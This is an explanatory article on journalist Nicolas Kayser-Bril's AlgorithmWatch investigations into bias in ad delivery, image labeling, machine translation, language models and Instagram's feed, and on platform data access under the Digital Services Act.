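# Nicolas Kayser-Bril's investigations of AI systems in Europe for AlgorithmWatch

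## Who Nicolas Kayser-Bril is and how he investigates algorithms

Nicolas Kayser-Bril is a French-German journalist who lives in Berlin. Since 2019 he has worked for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich, where he investigates the software that companies and public authorities in Europe use to make decisions about people. He tests commercial systems from the outside, asks authorities about the systems they run, and comments on European regulation and on the AI industry.

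He has a degree in economics and taught himself journalism and programming. In 2009 he began building small interactive applications based on datasets for *Le Monde* in Paris. A year later he set up the data journalism team at OWNI, a French news start-up, and from 2011 to 2017 he ran Journalism++, a data journalism agency he had co-founded. He was also a main author of the *Data Journalism Handbook*, a manual for reporters who work with data. His best-known project from those years is *The Migrants' Files*, a survey of migrants' deaths at Europe's borders, which won the Innovation Award in 2015, according to the European Press Prize's profile *Nicolas Kayser-Bril*. He was 32 when he did some additional editing for AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2019* (2019). At the time, he taught programming at a Berlin university, consulted for various organizations and wrote history books. He joined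 AlgorithmWatch's staff in 2019, according to reframe[Tech]'s *Nicolas Kayser-Bril*.

AlgorithmWatch's profile *Dr. Nicolas Kayser-Bril* lists him as Head of Journalism. The website now prints that title on his old articles too, such as *In a quest to optimize welfare management, Denmark built a surveillance behemoth* (2020). He was a reporter when that article was published, and the team pages of AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) list him as one.

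### AlgorithmWatch

Lorenz Matzat and Matthias Spielkamp co-founded AlgorithmWatch in 2017. Private foundations and individual donors fund it, and it describes itself as a research and advocacy organization. Both roles matter when reading Kayser-Bril's work. AlgorithmWatch publishes what it calls "journalistic investigations" on its *Stories* page. It also campaigns on its *Blog*. In August 2025, for example, it tried to use the Digital Services Act, the EU regulation on online platforms, against apps that produce naked pictures of people without their consent.

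The 2020 report combines the two activities. In its policy recommendations, Chiusi, Fischer and colleagues (2020) asked the EU to make member states keep public registers of the automated systems their authorities use. They also wanted a ban on public uses of face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance, and a legal right of access to data for researchers, civil society organizations and journalists. That access would help AlgorithmWatch's own reporters. The recommendations carry no byline, but Kayser-Bril was one of the report's four editors. Because the publisher of his findings has wanted stricter rules all along, readers have to judge the findings by how he obtained them.

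### Two terms: automated decision-making system and black-box test

AlgorithmWatch prefers the term "automated decision-making system" to "AI". The term means software, with or without machine learning, that makes or prepares decisions about people. In the summer of 2020 Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, used such a system to work out school-leaving grades after the pandemic closed schools. Thousands of students got lower grades than expected, and the government dropped the system after protests. In Estonia, another system pays family benefits to parents who never applied for them, because the state already holds the necessary data from the child's birth. Chiusi (2020) describes both examples in *Life in the automated society*, the introduction to the report. The term is useful because it also covers simple scoring formulas, which can deprive someone of a benefit or a university place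 just as a neural network can.

Outsiders can rarely read the code of these systems, but they can run black-box tests, which require no access to the code or data. They vary what goes into a system and compare what comes out. Suppose a website ranks applicants for a rented flat. A tester submits an application, then submits it again with only the applicant's age changed, from 30 to 60. If the second application ranks far lower, age may have made the difference. The ranking might also fluctuate by itself from one hour to the next, so the tester repeats the comparison with many applications and checks whether the gap persists. Even then, the test shows only that age has an effect, not why it does or whether anybody at the company intended it.

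### How he tests companies

In 2020, Kayser-Bril explained how he works in an interview with Vanessa Fillis, then a data journalism student at Birmingham City University, for the Online Journalism Blog. They discussed his test of how Facebook and Google distribute job ads. Fillis reports in *There are still many questions that are not answered* that he got the idea from reading about an experiment by American researchers at Northeastern University, which he saw he could repeat in Europe. This is a sensible way for a small newsroom to start, because the academics have already worked out the design and a similar result on a second continent makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

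He and the German data journalist Moritz Zajonz then bought ads on the service like any other advertiser, with a budget of 1,200 euros from a Journalismfund.eu grant. They did not spend all of it, because ads cost less in Europe than in the United States, and he told Fillis that many newsrooms could afford 1,000 euros for this kind of research. Advertisers see figures that the platform shows to nobody else, but they also depend on its goodwill, and Facebook suspended several of the campaigns on grounds that he called spurious. The ads also raised an ethical problem, since real people looking for work would see them, so he refused to advertise invented vacancies and sent anyone who clicked to a page of actual job offers.

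AlgorithmWatch published the data and code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone can redo the calculations, but not recreate the platforms as they were during those few hours in 2020.

Kayser-Bril says Google responded to the request for comment by suspending the advertising account, on the pretext that the journalists were trying to disturb its systems. Facebook called and asked for all the data, plus the names and contact details of every journalist involved. He declined, and neither company ever answered the questions.

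Kayser-Bril is fairly open about the limits of his work. The American team had found discrimination by race, and he said he could not test for it. He added that he saw no reason to think it was absent in Europe, which is a guess based on the similarity of the other results. His methods also vary between investigations. For a project on Instagram, he relied on volunteers who shared what the app showed them.

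### What he wrote for the Automating Society Report 2020

Nobody can buy test access to a welfare agency's fraud checks, so Kayser-Bril investigates state-run systems more like a conventional reporter, using official statistics, other people's studies and questions to the authorities. A good deal of this work appears in the 2020 report, which AlgorithmWatch published with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Under project manager Fabio Chiusi (2020), a network of researchers compiled more than 100 uses of automated decision-making in 16 European countries.

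The credits list him as the author of the research chapter on France and the journalistic stories on Denmark, France, Germany and Switzerland. A few months later he also edited the French edition, Chiusi, Fischer and colleagues' *Automating Society Report 2020* (2021), according to its imprint. Chiusi wrote the introduction, which makes the much broader claim that systems with clear benefits are rare in Europe. Kayser-Bril's chapters are drier and more sardonic. In *France* (2020), he remarks that the French government named its strategy "AI for humanity" without asking the non-French part of humanity.

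The Danish story concerns Udbetaling Danmark, an agency that has paid out most welfare benefits since 2012. From 2013 it linked its data on two million recipients with the tax, employment and business registers, and since 2015 it has also been able to look at their relatives and housemates. Staff search the combined data for suspicious patterns, such as women employed by a relative's company just long enough to qualify for maternity leave. In 2017 and 2018 the agency and the municipalities found half a billion crowns (about 70 million euros) in wrong payments. Kayser-Bril points out that this figure mixes honest errors with fraud and includes future payments that the checks prevented. In 2017, 91 people were reported to the police for fraud.

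The agency did not disclose how many people it had wrongly flagged, and without that number nobody can say how well the checks work. The body that runs it did not answer his request for comment. He writes five times in a short article that something is unclear, including whether the checks also look for people who receive too little. He does establish that the Danish data protection authority ruled that the blanket collection of data on recipients' relatives broke EU law. The agency at first refused to comply, and in March 2020 it told the authority that it had deleted the data.

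*Swiss police automated crime predictions but have little to show for it* (2020), which Kayser-Bril wrote for AlgorithmWatch, examines Precobs, a program that predicts where burglars will strike next. Three Swiss cantons used it. Burglaries fell steeply in those cantons, but they fell in the others too. Between 2012–2014 and 2017–2019, burglaries fell by 44% on the national average, and by less than that in Zürich and Aargau, two of the three cantons with Precobs. Kayser-Bril concludes that the software probably had little effect. The comparison is rough because Precobs arrived in Switzerland in 2013, so the "before" period may include some use of it, and because the cantons differ in many other ways. Still, it shows that the fall in burglaries is not by itself evidence that Precobs works, and he could make the comparison without access to the software.

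The same article covers Dyrias, which uses police officers' answers to 39 yes-or-no questions to score how likely a person is to attack their partner. The vendor claimed that it correctly identifies eight out of ten dangerous people. Another study found that six out of ten people it flagged were harmless. Both figures can be true. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people are dangerous, and a program flags 200 people, including 80 of the dangerous ones. It has found eight in ten dangerous people, but 120 of the 200 people it flagged, or six in ten, are harmless. Kayser-Bril attributes the figures to Dyrias applying the "dangerous" label liberally. The company disputes the results.

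He is less careful with a third tool, ROS, which sorts prisoners by their risk of reoffending. Only a quarter of those in its highest risk category committed further crimes after release, which he calls a false-positive rate of 75%. Statisticians normally use that term for the share of all people who don't reoffend whom the tool flags anyway. He does not give that figure, and it could be far lower. The one-quarter figure comes from a 2013 University of Zürich study. The tool was updated in 2017, and nobody had reviewed the update when he wrote.

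### The newsletter

AlgorithmWatch also publishes a free newsletter, *Automated Society*, every other week. On AlgorithmWatch's *Newsletters* page, the organization offers specialists analysis, summaries of academic publications and news from around the world, with an archive of more than 600 items, but does not name an author. Most of Kayser-Bril's articles between October 2025 and March 2026 came out on Fridays, two or four weeks apart, which fits the newsletter's schedule and suggests that he writes much of it. These articles cover platform work by cleaners, the colonial history of fingerprinting and what artificial butter has in common with artificial intelligence. Many are closer to essays than to investigations.

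### The failed analysis with ChatGPT

*How Not to* (Kayser-Bril, 2024) also describes a project that never produced a result, an attempt to measure how European newspapers write about AI. Kayser-Bril and his colleagues suspected that the press was repeating Silicon Valley executives' talk of an apocalyptic artificial general intelligence, a machine that would outperform humans at everything. They wanted to know how common this was, whether newspapers gave critics any space, whether some papers did better than others, and what had changed since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Earlier studies covered English-language media from 2015 to 2019 and media in France from 2000 to 2019, but the team wanted to study several European countries and include coverage up to late 2023.

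Kayser-Bril and his collaborators paid for LexisNexis, a database of newspaper articles, and searched for "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm" in nine outlets in English, Spanish and French from 2013 to 2023. They found more than 30,000 articles, which took hours to download. The files mixed the text of each article with information about it, many articles appeared more than once, and some had nothing to do with the search. Kayser-Bril calls the choice of LexisNexis their biggest mistake.

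They then worked with Boris Reuderink, an expert in statistics, to have ChatGPT 3.5 sort the articles into two groups, one for articles on AI's proven abilities and their risks, and the other for articles that dwelt on the futuristic risks of general intelligence. They labeled 150 randomly chosen articles by hand to show the model what they meant. Two groups soon proved too few, so they added four labels: the AI industry, legislation, the effects on work, and articles that treat software as if it were human.

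Labeling was hard even for people, because some articles described the end of humankind at length and then explained that it was unlikely. The team refined its definitions and settled its own disagreements, but ChatGPT's labels stayed inconclusive, and each new category led to more mistakes on the original two. Asking the model to highlight the most important sentences in an article did little to explain its choices. The connection to OpenAI's servers was slow and often stalled, so the team could not try a new approach on a large batch. The final labels were "fairly accurate" but still too poor to draw conclusions from.

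He does not think the model was to blame. Statistically, it performed correctly, given the examples it had. Any such system needs articles that people have labeled by hand, and journalists starting an investigation, who want to know quickly whether there is a story, rarely have time to label them. He suggests that counting words, or counting which words occur together, might have been enough. Shorter passages of a few sentences might also have been easier for both humans and machines.

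Much of this is convincing. The 150 examples were about half a percent of the collection, spread over six labels, and an article that raises a fear and then dismisses it does not fit a single label. But he doesn't report how accurate the model was or how often two people chose the same label, and he mentions no trial with a second model. Without those, it is hard to tell whether the model was weak or the categories were vague, and ChatGPT 3.5 is a poor guide to how current models would do on the same task. He also does not discuss the effect of separating "proven" risks from "futuristic" ones before the analysis began, which meant that a sober report on researchers' worries could end up in the same group as an executive's boast. His suspicion about the European press may well be right, but this project did not test it.

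## Tests for racial and gender bias in commercial AI systems

Most of Kayser-Bril's black-box tests check for discrimination by sex, skin color or origin. Some are based on a single altered photograph and others on thousands of ad displays, so their reliability varies widely.

### Image labels at Google and Apple

Google Vision is a service that labels the content of images. In April 2020 Kayser-Bril published two comparisons of how it labeled handheld infrared thermometers. One used photographs of two different people. Kayser-Bril (2020) reported in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* that Google Vision returned "gun" for the dark-skinned person and "electronic device" for the light-skinned one. The other used a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand, with and without an overlay that lightened the skin. According to Kayser-Bril in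 *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, the labels were "gun" for the dark hand and "tool" for the lightened one.

The pair of photographs proves little by itself, because pictures of two people can also differ in lighting, angle and background, and any of these can change a label. The altered hand is better evidence because almost nothing but the skin changed. Its color probably changed the label in that picture, although an overlay also changes the contrast between hand and thermometer. But one picture cannot show how often this happens, or whether light-skinned hands get the label "gun" just as often elsewhere. To find out, a tester would need hundreds of photographs, each edited to show several skin tones, and a count of the false positives for each tone.

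Google apologized. Tracy Frey, a director at the company, called the result unacceptable and acknowledged its connection with racism. She also said that Google had found objects mislabeled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and no evidence of systemic bias. The software could make the mistake with every skin tone and still make it more often with dark skin, and the quoted statement contains no error rates that would rule this out. Google adjusted the confidence scores, which estimate how likely a label is to be correct, and Google Vision now returns "gun" only when the score is high. This should reduce false alarms for everybody but also cause the software to miss some real guns, and it does not remove any association the model had learned.

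Kayser-Bril used Google's mistake with an image of a hand holding a thermometer to warn about police software. At least 11 local police forces in Europe were using computer vision to spot theft, assault or illegal dumping in surveillance footage. BriefCam, one of the suppliers, told him that its software could not discriminate because skin tone was not among its variables. He rightly calls this a misconception, as machine learning finds patterns that no programmer specified. Still, Google's mistake is not evidence about BriefCam's software. Kayser-Bril says that nobody knows how much such software affects discrimination in policing, and none of the vendors and cities he contacted had audited it for this.

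Kayser-Bril returned to the subject in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. A Berlin lawyer had noticed that his iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". When AlgorithmWatch slightly modified one of these images, which showed drawn characters, the label disappeared. Google Vision labeled the version with darker skin "Mammals", but not the other. With other cartoon characters, adding a dark overlay was enough "in most cases" to change the label from human to animal, but the article does not give the number of cases. It also includes a counterexample in which an iPhone labeled a white colleague's children "Animal".

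The article ends by calling the labels a continuation of two centuries of institutional racism rather than a fixable bug. A few paragraphs earlier it says, more cautiously, that nobody can identify the causes without an independent audit. Kayser-Bril's complaint that companies hide such errors instead of fixing them has better support. In 2015 Google Photos labeled two Black people "gorillas", and Google responded by blocking the label. In 2023, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, neither Google's nor Apple's photo app would find gorillas.

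### Job ads on Facebook and Google

In 2020, Kayser-Bril's team placed job ads for machine learning developers, truck drivers, hairdressers, child care workers, legal counsels and nurses in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. They targeted the ads only by location, which is mandatory. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, Facebook showed the German truck-driver ad to 4,864 men and 386 women (93% men). The child care ad, which ran at the same time, reached 6,456 women and 258 men (96% women). All the ads used the masculine form of the job title, so the wording cannot explain why so few men saw the child care ad.

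The cause is ad delivery optimization, the platform's choice of who sees an ad after the advertiser has set the target audience. Each time a user opens the page, eligible ads compete in an auction. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula that Facebook's parent company uses. An ad's total value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. As an example that ignores the quality score, a truck-driver ad and a shampoo ad might both bid one euro per click. Facebook estimates that 2% of men and 1% of women would click on the job ad, and that 1.5% of either would click on the shampoo ad. The job ad then wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so a modest difference in predicted interest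 keeps all the women from seeing it.

To see where the prediction came from, the team ran variants of the truck-driver ad in France. One used a form that covers both sexes (*chauffeur·se*), and another used only the feminine *chauffeuse*. A third showed a country road instead of a truck, and a fourth showed cosmetics. The audience's gender split depended mostly on the picture.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues at Northeastern University and elsewhere had already tested Facebook's ad delivery further, spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. In some, they made typically male and female pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered these ads to measurably different audiences. Since viewers could not see the pictures, automated classification of the images must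 have caused the difference. The researchers also found that the same ad reached over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% on a high one, because other advertisers bid more for women. AlgorithmWatch's result is far too lopsided for this market effect to explain it.

The results from Google were weaker. The gap between the ad most shown to women and the ad most shown to men never exceeded 20 percentage points, and it followed no consistent pattern. In Germany, women made up a larger share of the audience for the truck-driver ad than for any other. Google also required a manual bid per click, while Facebook set the bids itself, so the two platforms cannot be compared directly. Later American evidence suggests that Google's ad delivery is skewed by gender too. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) found that a US state agency's search ads for small-business support consistently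 skewed toward users whom Google labeled male.

Ad suspensions also left the European comparison incomplete. Facebook stopped all the Spanish ads after a few hours as a "get rich quick scheme" and stopped two Polish ads as political. The strongest findings come from Germany and France.

Several experts told AlgorithmWatch that the way Facebook, and possibly Google, delivered ads was indirect discrimination. In EU law, this is a seemingly neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A rule such as "show the ad to likely clickers" does not refer to sex, but it kept nearly all women from seeing the truck-driving jobs. A platform could still argue that efficient advertising justifies the practice. The bigger obstacle in 2020 was proving discrimination, because a woman who is never shown a job ad does not know she missed it.

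Equality bodies have since agreed with those experts. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness ran a similar test in several countries. Its ads for jobs such as mechanic went to men 90.9% of the time, and its ads for jobs such as preschool teacher went to women 78.6% of the time, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that this research established a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Discrimination is now easier to prove, since an outside test can oblige the company to explain itself. France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on October 10, 2025. Meta disagreed, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

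Neither decision forces Meta to change anything, because the Dutch institute issued an opinion and the French body a recommendation. In October 2026, a lawyer for the Dutch complainants told Anadolu Agency, in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, that the Dutch institute had found no discrimination by age. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over the company.

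A technical remedy exists in the United States. After a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice, Meta built what it calls the Variance Reduction System for housing ads, and later extended it to job and credit ads. The system compares a group's share of an ad's displays with its share of all ads recently shown to the eligible audience, and adjusts the bids to narrow the gap. For gender, the measure is

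variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|).

If men and women had each received half of the displays in AlgorithmWatch's German audience, the truck-driver ad would score about 0.43. Under the settlement, 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 displays must stay below 0.10.

Imana and colleagues ran identical ads with and without the system. The system reduced the variance but made ads more expensive, so the same budget reached fewer people. Splitting the budget into separate campaigns for each group worked better and cost less. Court oversight was due to run only until June 27, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

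### Google Translate

In 2020, Kayser-Bril tested Google Translate by translating the masculine and feminine forms of 11 occupations between German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French, which gave 440 translations in 20 directions. *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* counts 182 of them, or 41%, as wrong. Most errors turned a woman into a man, but stereotypes also turned men into women, as when the German *der Krankenpfleger* (male nurse) became the French *infirmière* (female nurse). Google had marked 68 of the wrong translations as "verified", a label it gives when several volunteers agree that a translation is correct.

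Google blamed a technique called bridging, which it uses because it lacks enough bilingual text for many pairs of languages. It translates first into English and then into the target language. The German *Krankenpfleger* (male nurse) becomes "nurse", which has no gender, so the second translation has to add one. Bridging also explains how the French *le chef* (the boss) became "leader" and then the German *der Führer*.

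The number of errors fits this account. If English erased the gender every time and every target language had two forms, one translation in each masculine-feminine pair would be wrong, for a total of 220 errors. The actual figure is somewhat lower, partly because some words, such as the Italian *insegnante* (teacher), are the same for both sexes. But bridging explains only why the gender gets lost. The system must have learned to turn nurses into women and presidents into men from the texts it was trained on.

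Kayser-Bril warns that Google Translate may do better on longer texts, where nearby words reveal the gender. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) tested this with 288 German sentences in which both the noun and a later pronoun mark the person's gender. Google Translate kept the right gender in 67% of the Spanish translations, 64% of the French and 52% of the Italian. OpenAI's small language model GPT-4o-mini kept it in 96%, 89% and 76%. The true scores may be somewhat higher, because Kappl's software sometimes failed to match a noun with its translation. Google Translate still had the problem years after Kayser-Bril's 2020 article, and GPT-4o-mini's results show that it was avoidable.

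When the original text doesn't specify gender, neither a masculine nor a feminine translation is simply right or wrong, but a system can still favor one. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports that every system tested favored masculine job titles when translating from Basque.

### Language models and image generators

Chatbots often refuse to say where people are most intelligent, but many will answer if they have to choose between two cities. In *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, Kayser-Bril (2026) borrowed this method from an academic paper and applied it to four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3, a model from the French company Mistral, the French research model Lucie, and PLLuM from Poland's digital ministry. He asked each model about each pair of cities twice. A city won or lost a point only if both answers agreed, and refusals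 did not count.

All four models placed Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top and Sofia, Marseille and Naples at the bottom. The Polish model did not favor Warsaw, and the French ones did not favor Paris. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, a fair amount of agreement for models with different training data.

It is less clear what the rankings measure. When Kayser-Bril asked for the most stupid cities, only Gemma 3 roughly reversed its list. Lucie and PLLuM ranked Vienna or Stockholm first in almost any category, and all four models ranked cities by an adjective he had made up. For at least two of the models, then, the test may have measured a tendency to name certain cities rather than an association with intelligence. He reports all this himself but still suggests that such associations could harm applicants when companies use language models to rank CVs,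 which he did not test. A direct test would give a model the same CV with only the city changed. Researchers in Mainz ran a similar test, giving models the same content in German dialects and in standard German. The models associated the dialects with negative traits, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects*.

His work on image generators began in 2023 with a comparison of 16 pictures per tool. For the 2024 European elections, he scaled it up to 8,700 images. *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* (Kayser-Bril, 2024) describes four gender-neutral prompts, such as a named person giving a speech to a crowd. The team ran them in English and German for every German candidate from the main democratic parties, using MidJourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E.

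The pictures rarely resembled the candidates, and some showed Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, as a goose. Women tended to look young, white and thin, and men appeared to be in their fifties, with a large chin and a beard. Some names produced pictures with headscarves or angry faces, which Kayser-Bril reads as a possible sign of anti-Muslim bias. He also showed that DALL·E rewrites prompts without telling ordinary users. Programmers could see that it had expanded a seven-word prompt about one candidate into a dinner scene with a Middle Eastern woman, a Hispanic man, a Black woman and a South Asian man.

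The article documents the rewriting well but gives little evidence for the claim in its full title that hiding biases makes them worse. The team did not count how often each stereotype appeared, because judging age, gender and especially race from a picture is difficult and an automated tool would have added its own errors. The choice is defensible, but without a count nobody can say whether the bias grew or shrank.

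Other people conducted AlgorithmWatch's better-known studies of chatbots and elections. Staff of the non-profit AI Forensics contributed to *Generative AI and elections* (2023), its joint report with AlgorithmWatch on Microsoft's Bing Chat. Marsh (2024) wrote *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, on three German state elections. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* presents the final results, which cover 598,717 responses. About 14% of GPT-4o's answers were inaccurate, compared with 5–10% for Microsoft's Copilot. After the researchers reported their first findings, Copilot blocked about 80% of election questions, up from 35%.

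### Missing data on race

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, but not how many Black or white people did. Ali and colleagues got around this with American voter records, which in some states include race. They found that ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white, while ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Many European countries keep no comparable records, so AlgorithmWatch could not repeat this part of the study. The Dutch complainants' lawyer suspects that ethnic origin affects who sees job ads, but the tests could only detect gender and age.

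Like Kayser-Bril, Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the American researchers, suspects that Facebook discriminates by race in Europe too, because he sees no reason why it would use a different mechanism there. But knowing that the mechanism is the same would not be enough to tell which groups are disadvantaged in Germany or France, or by how much.

Guessing people's race is a poor substitute. American auditors, and Meta itself, estimate it from surnames and zip codes. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that errors in these estimates can hide real discrimination. If 80% of the people who see an ad belong to group A, and the method misclassifies one in five people in each group, the auditor will see a share of only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which makes the skew look much milder than it is.

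There are serious arguments against collecting the data. Records that help an auditor find discrimination would also help anyone who wants to discriminate, and people may not want a company to hold or guess this information. *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise* adds that fixed racial categories come from the US census, fit Europe badly, erase people of mixed origin and treat race as a biological fact. It proposes measuring whatever triggers discrimination in a given place, such as skin tone, language or nationality. The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, takes a middle position. Its *Lutter contre les discriminations* (2024) complains that organizations lack the tools to measure discrimination in their own practices and calls for more research within the limits of EU data protection law.

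Kayser-Bril's test with the lightened hand measures skin tone instead of race and needs no information about anyone's origin. This works for image-labeling software because the tester chooses the pictures. In an ad test, the auditor has to learn who saw the ad, but Facebook's reports to advertisers don't include viewers' skin tone or race.

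## What can be learned when platforms and authorities do not disclose

Facebook gives advertisers audience figures for their ads, but it does not give outsiders even these figures for ordinary posts. In 2020, Kayser-Bril's team therefore asked Instagram users to share what appeared on their own screens, a method researchers call data donation.

### The Instagram experiment

The European Data Journalism Network, AlgorithmWatch's partner in the project, credits the investigation to Kayser-Bril, who coordinated it, and to Judith Duportail, Kira Schacht and Édouard Richard. Since 2016, Instagram has sorted each user's newsfeed by what it expects that user to care about. The team wanted to know whether this sorting favors pictures of lightly dressed people. Kayser-Bril reports in *Undress or fail* that a food entrepreneur with 53,000 followers had noticed that few of them seemed to see her pictures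 unless she posed in swimwear.

Volunteers installed a browser add-on and followed a few professional content creators, most of them in food, travel, fitness, fashion or beauty. At regular intervals the add-on opened the Instagram homepage and checked the posts at the top, usually 12 at a time. Whenever one came from a monitored creator, the add-on recorded an "encounter" in AlgorithmWatch's database. The team also collected the creators' posts and labeled the photos with Google Vision. A post counted as female nudity if the software returned "bikini", "lingerie", "brassiere" or "undergarment", and as male nudity if it returned "barechested" or "bodybuilder".

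The measure compares two shares:

ratio = category's share of posts shown to volunteers ÷ category's share of posts published

Schacht (2020), in *Undress or fail*, the data analysis behind the article of the same name, found female nudity in 244 of 1,831 published posts (13.3%) but in 609 of 2,924 encounters in volunteers' newsfeeds (20.8%), a ratio of 1.56. A ratio of 1 would mean that volunteers saw the category as often as its share of published posts would suggest. For male nudity the shares were 7% and 9.5%, a ratio of 1.35. Schacht had hypothesized that showing skin helps women but not men, and the part about men turned out to be wrong.

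The published article uses a slightly different sample of 1,737 posts by 37 creators from 12 countries, and gives figures of 54% for women and 28% for men. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear.

### How reliable the Instagram result is

A large share of the data came from very few volunteers, which can distort the ratio even if Instagram's algorithm does not favor any type of post. Suppose two creators publish 100 posts each. One shows swimwear in 30 of them and the other in none, so swimwear makes up 15% of all posts. If the volunteer who follows the first creator supplies three quarters of the encounters, swimwear will make up 22.5% of encounters (0.75 × 30%), and the ratio will be 1.5.

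Schacht saw this problem and repeated the comparison for each volunteer whose add-on had scanned the newsfeed more than 30 times, using only the creators that volunteer followed. Most volunteers still saw more nudity than those creators had published, but about a third did not fit the pattern. This comparison is better evidence than the headline figures, though Kayser-Bril's article understates the exceptions by calling them "a small minority".

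The significance test also has a weakness. It treats every encounter as an independent observation, but the add-on logged 3,177 encounters with only 549 different posts, so a single bikini picture that stayed at the top of a newsfeed could be counted many times. If the encounters were independent, the gap between 13.3% and 20.8% would be about 6.6 times the size of a typical chance fluctuation. If each of the 549 posts were counted only once and the shares stayed the same, it would still be about four times, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the result. The small number of people is harder to correct for, since only 26 volunteers contributed any data.

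Errors by Google Vision matter less here, because the same software labeled the published posts and the posts that volunteers saw.

Even a reliable ratio would not reveal the cause. Facebook, which owns Instagram, called the research "flawed in a number of ways" and said it ranks posts by the content and accounts a user has shown interest in, not by "the presence of swimwear". Kayser-Bril points to a 2015 patent in which Facebook's engineers list people's "state of undress" among the factors that could help predict a picture's engagement. The patent shows that Facebook considered this method, but not that it used it. His own explanation, according to The Next Web (2020), was that a minority of users treat Instagram as a free source of soft porn and that the algorithm perpetuates their bias. If so, Facebook's statement could be true in a narrow sense, because software that promotes popular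 pictures would produce the same pattern without any rule about swimwear.

The article's claim that Instagram "strong-arms" people into undressing is stronger than its data support. The experiment measured only what volunteers saw. The article relies on a handful of interviews for evidence on whether creators changed what they posted.

### The shutdown in 2021

About 1,500 people eventually installed the add-on, and newspapers used their data to study other questions. A Dutch experiment suggested that Instagram promotes pictures of faces and pushes down images that contain text. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that posts from the far right appeared higher in users' newsfeeds, according to AlgorithmWatch.

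In early May 2021, Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. It objected that the project broke its terms of service, which prohibit automated data collection. It also said the project violated the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because the add-on collected pictures by people who had not agreed to take part. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter, which AlgorithmWatch took as a thinly veiled threat. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only sharing their own newsfeeds and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival, which anyone could check in the published code.

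AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted its data on July 13, saying it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. Its media partners kept anonymized copies of the data. AlgorithmWatch made this public in August, after Facebook had shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who collected political ads with a similar add-on.

Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* includes Facebook's full answer. The company denied threatening to sue and said it had contacted AlgorithmWatch several times so that the project could comply with the terms and continue, as it does with other research groups.

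The two accounts differ mainly on what "more formal engagement" meant. A small organization had reason to read the phrase as a legal threat, and Facebook did send such letters to others. Kayser-Bril reports in *Facebook goes after the creator of InstaPy* that Facebook's lawyer sent a cease-and-desist letter that November to Tim Grossmann, the programmer of a tool that automates likes. The privacy objection also had some merit. Under the GDPR, receiving personal data and deleting it at once still counts as processing, so AlgorithmWatch needed a legal basis for it. It may well have had one, but no court decided the question.

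### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

Kayser-Bril wrote in the Instagram article, before the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), that no authority in Europe had the power or the tools to audit the giant platforms. He added that outsiders could never draw definitive conclusions without Facebook's internal data. AlgorithmWatch, as an organization, campaigned for a legal right to that data.

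Article 40 of the DSA now creates such a right. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes. Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly available on the platform. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data that is not public, such as moderation records or logs of what users saw. The Instagram add-on was an attempt to reconstruct such exposure logs with data from 26 volunteers.

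The second route had produced no data by September 2026. Regulators had not approved any requests under Article 40(4), according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants must work at an academic institution, study a "systemic risk" such as harm to elections or fundamental rights, show that they cannot get the data elsewhere, and meet strict security standards. They must apply separately for each platform. The regulator of the country where the platform is based decides, and for most platforms this is Ireland's. A newsroom would therefore need a university as a partner.

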